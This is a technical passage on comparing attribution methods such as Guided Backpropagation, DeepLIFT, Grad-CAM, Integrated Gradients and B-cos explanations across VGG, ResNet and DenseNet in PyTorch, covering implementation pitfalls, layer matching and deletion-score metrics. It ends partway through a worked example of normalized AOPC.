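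For example, let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3h)$, with $x$ positive. If all three ReLUs have hooks, the gradients arriving at the last two are 2 and −1. Guided Backpropagation keeps the 2, drops the −1 and gives $x$ a score of 2. If the last two are function calls without hooks, both gradients pass through, and $h$ receives $2 - 3 = -1$. The hook on the first ReLU changes this to 0, so $x$ disappears from the map. The function's true slope is −1, so neither result describes it well, and the two results come from different methods that are both called Guided Backpropagation.

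The last ReLU in PyTorch's DenseNet is one such function call. For each channel, the gradient reaching this ReLU has the same sign as the classifier's weight for the class, so Guided Backpropagation should discard every channel with a negative weight. Because the ReLU is a function call, Guided Backpropagation keeps those channels.

DeepLIFT compares the image with a baseline. Ancona and colleagues show that its basic rule multiplies $x - \bar x$, the difference between image and baseline, by a modified gradient. The slope of each ReLU is replaced by

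$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

where $z$ and $\bar z$ are the unit's inputs for the image and the baseline. Take the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0. Here $z = -1$ and $\bar z = 1$, so the ratio is $(0-1)/(-1-1) = 0.5$, and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole change in output. If the software misses the ReLU, it uses the ordinary slope of 0 and the attribution is 0.

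Captum's handling of functional ReLUs in DeepLIFT depends on the version. According to Captum's *FAQ*, DeepLIFT, DeepLiftShap, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution do not work properly with them. But the current source code intercepts function calls for DeepLIFT, including ReLU and max pooling, so it should handle DenseNet's last ReLU. It does not do this for Guided Backpropagation. A paper that uses Captum's DeepLIFT on DenseNet should therefore state the library version.

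ResNet has a different problem because it reuses modules. In PyTorch's ResNet-50, each block runs a single ReLU module three times. Captum's DeepLIFT stores the module's input and output during the forward pass, so each run overwrites the values from the one before. The backward pass uses the stored values for the last run and then deletes them, so it stops with an error when it reaches the second run. Guided Backpropagation's hook stores nothing on the module and uses only the gradient, so reuse need not be a problem.

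Reusing a module can still cause a silent mistake when a researcher asks for attributions at an inner layer. If a module runs several times, Captum generally computes attributions for its last run. A ResNet-50 block reuses one ReLU, so a researcher who selects that ReLU to study the block's first convolution would get a map for the end of the block.

The SHAP library's DeepExplainer, which extends DeepLIFT, had the same restriction to modules when *PyTorch Deep Explainer* (gabrieltseng, 2018) added PyTorch support. The proposal includes two versions of a small digit classifier, one that works and one that fails because it calls ReLU, max pooling and dropout as functions.

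DeepExplainer can also fail on in-place ReLUs, which overwrite their input to save memory. A traceback in the forum thread *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch* ends in an error at such a ReLU in a ResNet. A commenter in a GitHub discussion of a fix by the user aljkor reports that the problem makes EfficientNetV2 unusable with SHAP.

### The fix and two checks

The fix is to create a separate ReLU module for every place where the network applies one. For PyTorch's ResNet-50, this takes a new version of the block:

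```python
class Block(Bottleneck):
    def __init__(self, *args, **kwargs):
        super().__init__(*args, **kwargs)
        del self.relu
        self.relu1 = nn.ReLU()
        self.relu2 = nn.ReLU()
        self.relu3 = nn.ReLU()

    def forward(self, x):
        skip = x if self.downsample is None else self.downsample(x)
        out = self.relu1(self.bn1(self.conv1(x)))
        out = self.relu2(self.bn2(self.conv2(out)))
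        return self.relu3(self.bn3(self.conv3(out)) + skip)

model = ResNet(Block, [3, 4, 6, 3])
model.relu = nn.ReLU()
model.load_state_dict(original.state_dict())
model.eval()
```

A ReLU has no trained weights, so the original weights load unchanged. The equivalent edit for DenseNet adds one ReLU module in the constructor and calls it instead of the ReLU function. DenseNet's other ReLUs and those in VGG also compute in place, and a short loop can turn this off by setting `inplace` to `False` on each module. None of these edits changes what the network computes, so the class scores should match the original's exactly or to within rounding.

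Counting shows whether any ReLU is still missing. The counts below follow from PyTorch's layouts before the fix:

| Network | ReLU operations per image | ReLU modules | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 121 | 120 | 1 |

After the fix, the number of ReLU modules should equal the number of ReLU operations. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook* describes a hook that runs before every module, so a counter in it can record how often ReLU modules run. On the unedited DenseNet-121, the counter would reach only 120. It counts only forward runs, so a careful tester also puts a counter in the library's backward hook and checks that the two totals match.

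DeepLIFT allows a stronger check, because its attributions should add up to $f(x) - f(\bar x)$. Captum returns the gap between their sum and this difference if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`. In the one-variable example, the gap is 0 with the hook and 1 without it. DeepExplainer averages over many baselines, so its values should add up to the output minus the average output on those baselines, according to SHAP's documentation.

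The sum check needs several images because a missed ReLU makes no difference where a unit is active for both the image and the baseline, or inactive for both. In those cases, the ratio equals the ordinary slope. The check also applies to other nonlinear layers. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, the documentation of a genomics library, warns that any nonlinear layer missing from a library's list of special cases leads to wrong attributions.

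A gap does not always come from a coding mistake. Ancona and colleagues show that under the basic DeepLIFT rule, attributions can fail to add up to the change in output when a network multiplies activations together, as EfficientNet's gates do. Captum's current code has a separate rule for products. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet contain no such products, so a large gap in these networks is a reason to look for a missed layer. Guided Backpropagation's attributions need not add up to any particular value, so the main check for that method is counting layers.

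### A new head for CAM

CAM depends on the kind of head that ResNet and DenseNet have, which averages each feature map and then weights the averages. With feature maps $A^k$ of $Z$ locations each and classifier weights $w_k$ for the class, the score apart from its bias is

$$f = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket is the contribution of one location, and CAM displays it as the map. VGG's fully connected layers do not allow this rearrangement.

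Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rebuilt VGG16. They removed everything after the last convolution, including the final pooling layer, so the feature maps stayed at 14×14. They then added a 3×3 convolution with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a single classification layer, and trained the new network further on ImageNet. These changes replaced about 124 million of VGG16's 138 million weights with fewer than 6 million.

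The conversion raised the classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. The top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the five highest scores, rose from 11.4% to 12.2%. The rise of about two points in classification error is modest for a network that lost most of its weights, but the new model makes different predictions on some images and has different final features.

Grad-CAM removed the need for this conversion by replacing the classifier weight with an average gradient, which equals $w_k/Z$ in a network with CAM's head. This gradient exists for any differentiable head, including VGG's, so the user can keep the original weights and lose no accuracy.

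### Networks without bias terms

Removing the bias terms makes several attribution methods agree. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) builds on a simple property of such networks. Convolutions without a bias, ReLUs and pooling layers all scale with their input: doubling the input doubles the output. The same then holds for the whole network, so for any positive $\alpha$

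$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $\alpha \nabla f(\alpha x) = \alpha \nabla f(x)$. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to the image. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along that line, so with a zero baseline it reduces to Input×Gradient:

$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

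The explanation takes one gradient computation instead of the usual 20 to 300. Its values sum exactly to the class score, because the score for an all-zero input is zero.

LRP's epsilon rule also agrees with these methods, because it already matches Input×Gradient in ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues show that without biases it also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline. Four methods therefore produce the same map on a bias-free VGG. A study that ranked them on the converted network would find a tie, and could not use it to infer their ranking on the original.

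The conversion needs training because the network relies on its biases. It must also remove batch normalization, since the stored mean and learned shift act as a bias at test time. In the 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, removing normalization alone barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy, but also removing the remaining biases lowered it to 73.51%. In the 2021 paper, top-5 accuracy fell by a fraction of a point for VGG16 and by more than a point for ResNet-50. The paper's ImageNet experiments did not include DenseNet, where the conversion would have to remove a normalization layer before every ReLU.

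### B-cos networks

B-cos networks change the neuron itself. An ordinary neuron computes the product $w \cdot x$, which can be large because the input matches the weights or simply because the input is large. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, scale the output down when the two point in different directions:

$$\text{output} = |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w \cdot x$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\cos(x, \hat w)$ measures how well the input aligns with it. With $B = 1$ the neuron is linear. With $B = 2$, a common choice, poor alignment reduces the output more. For the input $(3, 4)$, a neuron with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ is perfectly aligned and outputs 5 in both cases. A neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs 3 with $B = 1$ and 1.8 with $B = 2$. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they respond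 to.

The same formula gives the explanation. For a given image, the scaling factor is a fixed number, so each layer acts as a matrix, and multiplying these matrices gives a single matrix $W(x)$ for the whole network. Input $i$ contributes $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$ to the score for class $c$, and the contributions add up to that score, apart from any constant added at the output.

This built-in explanation differs from Input×Gradient on the same network because the ordinary gradient also includes changes in the scaling factor. For the neuron with weights $(1, 0)$, the built-in contributions are 1.8 and 0, while Input×Gradient gives about 2.95 and −1.15. The second value is negative because increasing the second input turns the input vector further from the weight vector. Both pairs sum to 1.8, so you can't tell from the sum which one the software computed.

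Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos versions of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet perform similarly to the standard networks on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues list an accuracy of 75.88% for the B-cos ResNet-50 and 76.12% for the standard version.

B-cos networks originally had to be trained from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) start from a pretrained model instead. An ordinary layer is already a B-cos layer with $B = 1$ and weights of unrestricted length, so the conversion can begin with a network that computes the same function as the pretrained model. Raising $B$ and removing the biases then changes the function, and further training restores the accuracy. They found that the converted models were about as interpretable as B-cos models trained from scratch, were often more accurate, and took much less compute to train.

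The table gives the accuracy before and after each conversion. It should not serve as a ranking, since the training recipes differ.

| Conversion | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head for CAM | VGG16 | 68.8% | 66.6% |
| No normalization | ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 75.81% |
| No normalization or biases | ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 73.51% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 75.88% |

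Networks with similar accuracy can behave differently. In one test, Hesse and colleagues removed from each image the single patch whose removal most impaired the network's performance. Accuracy fell to 41.94% for the standard ResNet-50 and to 34.13% for the B-cos version, although the two are almost equally accurate on intact images.

### What a better score for the converted network shows

Suppose a B-cos ResNet-50 with its built-in explanation scores higher than the original ResNet-50 with Integrated Gradients. Both the network and the explanation method differ, so the higher score could mean that the built-in explanation is better or that the converted network is easier to explain by any method.

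The control is to run the same post-hoc methods, meaning methods that work on a finished network, on the converted network too. With invented scores:

| | Integrated Gradients | Built-in explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.20 | Not available |
| Converted network | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The converted network with its built-in explanation leads the original network with Integrated Gradients by 0.20. Changing the network raises the Integrated Gradients score by 0.15, and the built-in explanation adds only 0.05. Without the control of running Integrated Gradients on the converted network, a reader might credit the built-in explanation with the whole 0.20. The split depends on which post-hoc method is used, so a study should include several, especially the one that does best on the converted network.

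The 0.05 is the safer figure because both scores come from the same network. The 0.15 compares two networks, so it is valid only if the score means the same thing on both. It also includes the effect of any extra training, which the researcher can separate out by training the original, unconverted network for the same number of additional rounds.

Hesse and colleagues apply the control in one part of their benchmark, where they ran the same methods on ResNet-50 with normalization, without normalization, and without both normalization and biases. Scores rose for all or nearly all methods at each step, so the gain comes mainly from the changes to the network. Their main ranking instead compares the built-in explanations of B-cos and of BagNet, a network that classifies from small patches, with post-hoc methods on a standard ResNet-50. Because the networks differ as well as the methods, the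 large lead of the built-in explanations is a result about combinations of network and explanation method.

The published comparison of CAM and Grad-CAM on VGG16 has the same weakness. Selvaraju and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on the original network and took CAM's results from the converted one. Their localization test counts an image as correct only if the network predicts the right class and the box drawn from the map matches the annotated box:

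| | Classification error | Localization error | Correct boxes among correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original VGG16 | 30.38% | 56.51% | 62.5% |
| CAM, converted VGG16 | 33.40% | 57.20% | 64.3% |

The last column is a new calculation from the published errors. For CAM, 66.60% of all images were correctly classified and 42.80% had both the correct class and a correct box, which gives $42.80/66.60 = 64.3\%$. Among correctly classified images, CAM's boxes were correct slightly more often than Grad-CAM's, although the two networks did not classify the same images correctly. Grad-CAM's small lead in localization therefore came from the original network's higher classification accuracy.

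The control needs no new experiment here, because Grad-CAM on the converted VGG16 gives the same positive evidence as CAM up to a constant factor. The gap between the two rows must therefore come from the networks and from details such as the threshold for drawing a box, so it is not evidence that either method localizes better.

Maps from a converted network also explain that network rather than the original. If a hospital uses a standard VGG16, a map from a CAM or B-cos version of it explains a model that the hospital does not run. The built-in explanation becomes relevant only if the hospital is willing to replace its classifier, and then the new model's accuracy and behaviour matter as much as its maps.

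## Explaining the same part of the network at the same resolution

Two attribution methods can explain different amounts of the same unmodified network. Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional feature maps, so it explains only how the head turns those maps into a class score. The head contains one of the 50 layers with trained weights in ResNet-50, one of 121 in DenseNet-121 and three of 16 in VGG16. Integrated Gradients normally starts from the pixels and explains every layer. Grad-CAM therefore has a much easier task than Integrated Gradients when their usual maps are compared.

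### Splitting the network in two

Rao and colleagues describe the difference by splitting the network $f$ into two parts:

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

The front part of the network, $f_{\text{pre}}$, counts as fixed preprocessing, and the attribution method scores only the values it passes to the rest, $f_{\text{explain}}$. For Integrated Gradients at the pixels, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing. For Grad-CAM, it normally contains all the convolutional layers. The rule is to compare methods only when both start from the same layer.

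Most methods can attribute the network's output to the activations of any layer. At a hidden layer, Input×Gradient multiplies each activation, instead of each pixel, by its gradient, and occlusion covers part of the feature maps. Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline at that layer. All-zero feature maps and the feature maps of a black image are both reasonable baselines, but they can give different attributions, so a study should state which one it used.

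Later layers make the task easier because their feature maps already respond to objects and their parts. An explanation map from the last layer tends to highlight the object, but it is coarse and leaves most of the network unexplained. A map at the pixels covers the whole computation in fine detail, but is often too noisy to help a reader. The right layer depends on the purpose of the map, and the rule only requires all methods to use the same one.

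### The grid pointing game and the disconnected grid

To compare methods at each layer, Rao and colleagues use the grid pointing game, a test from earlier work by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele. It joins images of different classes into a grid and computes an attribution map for the class of one image. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on that image:

$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_N}$$

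Here $i$ is the image whose class the map explains, $P_j$ is the sum of all positive pixel attributions on image $j$, and $N$ is the number of images in the grid. If the four images of a 2×2 grid receive 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive attribution, a map explaining the first image's class scores 0.6. A map that places all its positive attribution on the correct image scores 1, and one that spreads it evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

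An accurate map can score low if the network used evidence from another image in the grid. In one example, a grid contains two breeds of dog, and features of one dog raise the network's score for the other breed. VGG adds a further complication because its head slides across the grid's feature maps and averages the scores from 64 positions, only four of which line up with a single image.

The disconnected grid, which Rao and colleagues call DiFull, removes this doubt. As in the earlier LRP example, each image has its own pass through the network and its own head, so when a method explains one head's output, any attribution to the other three images is an error. Deleting pixels does not guarantee that the deleted region has no influence, because the shape and position of the filler may still affect the network. The test also puts two images of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods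 that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

The guarantee covers only the disconnected images. A map that marks only the sky behind a bird scores 1 if the sky belongs to the correct image. Passing the disconnected test is therefore necessary for a good method, but not sufficient.

A third version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutional layers on the whole grid, so features near a border can influence the neighbouring image's score. Its results were close to those of the disconnected grid.

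### Results at the same layer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, first ran these tests on VGG11 and ResNet18. The extended study added VGG19, ResNet152, GoogLeNet and two ResNet variants, ResNeXt and Wide ResNet. None of these seven networks is a DenseNet, so any conclusion about DenseNets from these tests is an extrapolation.

Each method produced 2,000 maps per test. For the grid pointing game, these came from 500 grids with four maps each. The disconnected versions used 1,000 grids with two maps each, only for the corners that share a class. The main experiments covered 12 methods at three depths: the pixels, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer.

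| Method | Grid game, pixels | Grid game, final layer | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | Poor | Good | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Marks both images of the shared class |
| LRP, mainly with the positive-only rule | Good | Good | Near perfect |
| Occlusion | Mixed | Good | Near perfect at the pixels, slightly worse later |
| RISE | Poor | Mixed | Poor |

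At the input pixels, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient placed almost as much positive attribution outside the correct image as inside it. Both improved steadily with depth, and at the final layer they localized about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly everywhere except near the final layer. On VGG19, its median score at the pixels was below that of a flat map. The usual comparison, with Grad-CAM at the final layer and the other methods at the pixels, would therefore have shown a large lead for Grad-CAM that disappears when the methods explain the same layers.

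On ResNet, that tie follows from algebra. At the final layer, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every location of channel $k$, where $w_k$ is the classifier weight and $Z$ the number of locations. Multiplying by the activations and summing over channels gives

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z} A^k_{ij}$$

This is also Grad-CAM's weighted sum before its outer ReLU. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same result, because the gradient is constant along the path. Five of the seven networks have such a head, so agreement between the methods is informative only for VGG11 and VGG19, whose heads contain ReLUs and a separate weight for each location.

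LRP scored well at every depth, but the earlier example of two cancelling neurons shows that its near-perfect result on the disconnected grid is fragile.

To avoid judging methods by a few chosen examples, Rao and colleagues also sorted each method's maps by score, divided them into six groups, with the best 2% and the worst 2% in separate groups, and averaged the maps within each group. Even methods that did well overall had poor maps in the worst group. In the ordinary grid, many of these poor maps highlighted features of another image that resembled the class, and the network may have used those features.

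### Why Grad-CAM marks disconnected images

Grad-CAM's error on the disconnected grid comes from averaging the gradient. Suppose one channel has an activation of 5 in each of the two corners with the same class and 0 elsewhere. The head for the top-left image reads only the top-left corner, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 in the other three cells:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Score |
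|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Input×Gradient | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and applies that weight everywhere, so it also marks the bottom-right image. Input×Gradient and Layer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, avoid this error because they use the gradient at each location instead of averaging it.

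This failure matters more for VGG than for ResNet or DenseNet, whose ordinary heads give every location the same weight. Grad-CAM fails on a disconnected ResNet only because the test replaces that head. But if VGG's own head uses a feature in one corner but not in another, Grad-CAM can mark both corners.

Draelos and Carin make a similar criticism in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient before summing over channels, so it amounts to Input×Gradient at the chosen layer. They prove that, for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM's maps reflect the locations the model used. In one example, Grad-CAM suggests that a network recognized a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the image contributed.

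The proof is of limited use for comparing the three families. It applies to ResNet and DenseNet, which end in one fully connected layer, but global average pooling comes before that layer, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree on the positive evidence at the input to the pooling. The two methods can differ on VGG, but the proof does not apply there because VGG ends in three fully connected layers. HiResCAM is still worth including in a comparison, because a large gap between its map and Grad-CAM's on VGG shows that averaging the gradient discarded information.

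### Smoothing and batch normalization

Pixel-level maps score poorly partly because positive and negative values alternate between neighbouring pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the correct image have attributions of 5 and −4, and two in another image have 4 and −5. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct image, which is $5/(5+4) = 0.56$. Averaging each pair first gives 0.5 and −0.5, which raises the score to 1.

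Rao and colleagues applied this idea by blurring the signed maps with a Gaussian kernel $K$ pixels wide and a standard deviation of $K/4$. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients computed at the pixels and blurred with $K = 257$ scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer, although it explained the whole network. The blur slightly lowers scores on the disconnected grid because it spreads some attribution across the borders between images. Unlike SmoothGrad, the blur needs no extra runs of the network.

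They also checked whether the methods succeed on the same images. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores of Grad-CAM at the final layer and those of each blurred map at the pixels:

| Network and method | No blur | $K=33$ | $K=65$ | $K=129$ | $K=257$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ResNet152, Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
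| VGG19, Input×Gradient | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| ResNet152, Input×Gradient | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

At $K = 129$, the standard deviation is about 32 pixels, the width of one location in ResNet152's final feature map for these 448×448 grids. Blurring therefore removes roughly the detail that Grad-CAM lacks, and much of the original gap came from comparing a fine map with a coarse one.

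Blurring did not improve Input×Gradient on ResNet18 or on VGG19 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues attribute this to normalization scrambling the signs of contributions. They add that the biases then indicate whether a contribution counts for or against the class, but Input×Gradient attributes nothing to the biases. Blurring did improve Integrated Gradients on ResNet18, which fits this explanation because that method's attributions add up to the whole change in output.

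The evidence for the explanation is thin, with only one pair of networks, VGG19 with and without normalization, and one outcome, the grid score after blurring. It does not include measurements of the signs of the contributions or of how much of the output comes from biases. The two networks also differ in their trained weights and in accuracy (72.4% and 74.2%).

The part about signs is doubtful because of the order of the layers. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*, a ReLU follows every normalization layer, so the next convolution never receives a negative input. This does not affect the part about biases.

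Merging the normalization layers into the convolutions would not make blurring work, because Input×Gradient gives the same map before and after merging. If normalization is responsible, the effect comes from what the network learned while training with it. Repeating the test on the ResNet-50 that Hesse and colleagues trained without normalization would show whether the explanation holds outside VGG. DenseNet would be another useful case because it has a normalization layer before almost every convolution.

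### A flat gradient before global average pooling

A plain gradient map at the final layer is useless for ResNet because the gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every location, so the map is flat whatever the image contains. It scores 0.25 in a 2×2 grid. Rao and colleagues found such constant scores for the gradient and Guided Backpropagation on the five networks with global average pooling.

VGG's gradient does vary between locations. Part of the variation comes from the last max-pooling layer, which passes the gradient only to the largest value in each 2×2 window and produces a checkerboard-like pattern. If VGG beats ResNet with the plain gradient at this layer, the result reflects the heads and doesn't show which network has clearer evidence. Input×Gradient is the better choice there because multiplying by the activations restores the differences between locations.

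The gradient map is also flat for DenseNet if the researcher takes it directly before the pooling. It is not flat one step earlier, before the last ReLU, because the ReLU blocks the gradient wherever a channel is inactive. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to DenseNet at this earlier point.

### The usual Grad-CAM layer in each family

PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the guide to a package of Grad-CAM methods, recommends `layer4[-1]` for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and `features[-1]` for VGG and DenseNet-161. PyTorch's code shows that these names refer to different kinds of layer:

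| | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended layer | `features[-1]` | `layer4[-1]` | `features[-1]` |
| Operation at that layer | Final max pooling | Whole last block | Final batch normalization |
| Position relative to the last convolutional ReLU | After | After | Before |
| Map size for a 224×224 image | 7×7 | 7×7 | 7×7 |
| Part that Grad-CAM explains | Three fully connected layers | Average pooling, one fully connected layer | ReLU, average pooling, one fully connected layer |

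For VGG, this differs from the original Grad-CAM method, in which Selvaraju and colleagues use the rectified 14×14 maps of the last convolutional layer. In PyTorch's VGG, these maps are the output of `features[-2]`, the ReLU just before the final pooling. "Grad-CAM at the last layer" can therefore mean a map with 196 values or one with 49.

In ResNet, explaining the last convolution is different from explaining the output of the last block. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the last block adds the skip connection after its final convolution and normalization, then applies a ReLU. A map computed at `layer4[-1].conv3`, the last convolution in ResNet-50, therefore leaves out the activations from the skip connection.

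For DenseNet, the position before the ReLU can change the explanation. The maps there contain negative values that the classifier never receives, and Grad-CAM multiplies them by the channel's weight. Suppose a channel has the values 4, −2, −2 and −2 at four locations, and that $w_k/Z$ is −1:

| | First location | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the class score | −4 | 0 |
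| Grad-CAM after the ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM before the ReLU | 0 | 0.5 |

Before the ReLU, the gradient is −1 at the first location and 0 elsewhere, so its average is −0.25. Multiplying this average by the channel's value of −2 at the three locations where the ReLU switched it off gives each of them a positive score of 0.5. A real DenseNet-121 map sums 1,024 channels, so such errors may partly cancel. Input×Gradient and HiResCAM give the same map before or after the ReLU, because the gradient is zero wherever the ReLU blocks the value.

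PyTorch's DenseNet code creates another problem because the last ReLU overwrites its input in memory. If software stores a reference to the normalization layer's output instead of a copy, that reference will later point to the rectified values. Printing the smallest stored value is a quick check, since a negative number means the maps come from before the ReLU. Turning the last ReLU into a module, as for Guided Backpropagation, and selecting that module solves the problem.

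The last rectified feature maps before the head are a good choice for comparing the three families. These are the outputs of `features[-1]` for VGG, `layer4[-1]` for ResNet and the new ReLU module for DenseNet, and all three are 7×7 for a 224×224 image. A study meant to reproduce the original Grad-CAM on VGG can also report the 14×14 map.

Matching earlier layers is harder, because two layers can agree in resolution but not in depth. Rao and colleagues used the ninth convolution of VGG19 and the third stage of ResNet152 as their middle layers. Both produce 56×56 maps for a 448×448 grid, but the VGG19 layer comes after 9 of 16 convolutions (56%), while the end of the ResNet152 stage comes after 34 of the 151 on the main path (23%). Matching by resolution is better when the score depends on the size of the map, and matching by depth is better for asking how much of the computation a method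 can explain. In a further analysis, Rao and colleagues scored every layer, which avoids having to choose.

### Settings to hold fixed

Every map should explain the same output, normally the class score before the softmax step. PyTorch's VGG, ResNet and DenseNet return these scores directly. The example code in PyPI's guide uses the scores for the maps but softmax probabilities to measure how the network's confidence changes, so a study that copies both examples tests a different quantity from the one its maps explain.

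The researcher also has to combine the channels at each location into one number. If the red, green and blue values of a pixel have attributions of 3, −2 and −1, the attributions sum to 0, their absolute values to 6 and the positive ones to 3. Rao and colleagues summed the channels for every method, but took absolute values for the gradient and Guided Backpropagation. That is defensible, since those two methods measure sensitivity, but a study should treat each method the same way on every network.

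How a method treats negative values can matter more than which method is used. When Selvaraju and colleagues removed Grad-CAM's outer ReLU, its localization error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Using absolute gradients lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%. They warn that this test hardly measures whether a map separates classes, because most ImageNet images contain only one class.

If a map has no positive values, the grid score's denominator is zero and the score is undefined. Rao and colleagues set the score to 0 in such cases. A study should report how often this happens on each network, since a few such maps can noticeably lower an average.

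Enlarging a coarse map also changes its score. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, blends neighbouring values, so a location next to the border between two images loses one eighth of its attribution to the other image. Suppose a map is uniform over the correct image in a 2×2 grid and zero elsewhere. If each image covers 14×14 locations, as at VGG19's last convolution, the enlarged map scores 0.982. If each covers 7×7, as in ResNet152, it scores 0.965. VGG19 would lead by almost two points even though both maps were perfect. Computing the score on the coarse map before enlarging it removes the difference.

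Rescaling a map for display can change the score too. Dividing every value by the maximum has no effect because the score is a ratio, but subtracting the minimum first can change it. If the four images receive 3, 0, 0 and −1, the first scores 1. Subtracting the minimum turns these values into 4, 1, 1 and 0, and the score falls to 0.67. The score falls further for networks whose maps contain larger negative values, so researchers should compute scores before rescaling the maps for display.

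Occlusion needs a patch of comparable size on every network. Rao and colleagues used patches of 5×5 locations at the final layer. Each location spans 16 pixels of the grid in VGG19 and 32 in ResNet152, so the patch covers 80×80 pixels in VGG19 and 160×160 in ResNet152. Setting the patch width as a fixed share of the image width would make the patches comparable.

Optional smoothing should be the same for every network. The PyPI package can average maps over flipped and brightened copies of the image, keep only the first principal component of the weighted activations, or average maps from several layers. Each option changes what the map shows, and averaging over layers also changes which part of the network the map explains. The main comparison should leave all three off, and a study that tests one of them should apply it to every network.

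## Why deletion scores cannot be compared directly between models

A deletion score measures how much the network's output changes, so it depends on the network as well as the map. Matching the layer, resolution and settings of two maps does not remove this dependence. Two equally faithful maps can score differently because one network uses fewer regions, makes more confident predictions, or has an output that changes more when a patch is blanked out.

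### The area over the perturbation curve

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Pahde and colleagues used to measure faithfulness, averages the fall in the output as the $N$ regions of an image disappear one by one:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(x) - f\big(x^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the image after the first $i$ removals. If the most relevant regions are removed first, the output falls early for a good map, so a higher score is better. If the least relevant regions are removed first, the output stays almost unchanged until late for a good map, so a lower score is better. Researchers who work on text call these two versions comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The same methods can rank differently under the two orders, so researchers should report which order they used.

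Many papers instead report the area under the deletion curve, which is the average remaining output, or $f(x) - \text{AOPC}$. Others report an insertion score, which starts from an empty image and restores the most relevant regions first. Insertion passes through the same images as least-relevant-first deletion, in reverse, if both use the same filler, but they usually use different ones. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the standard practice of deleting with zeros and inserting into a blurred image.

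### Two perfect maps with different scores

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show the problem with two linear models that each take four inputs:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When every input is 1, both models output 1. The correct attributions are simply the weights, because removing an input (setting it to 0) lowers the output by exactly its weight. Removing the inputs in the correct order, most relevant first, gives these results:

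| Step | $f_1$ loses | Total fall | $f_2$ loses | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_4$ (0.4) | 0.4 | $x_3$ (0.7) | 0.7 |
| 2 | $x_2$ (0.3) | 0.7 | $x_4$ (0.2) | 0.9 |
| 3 | $x_1$ (0.2) | 0.9 | $x_2$ (0.1) | 1.0 |
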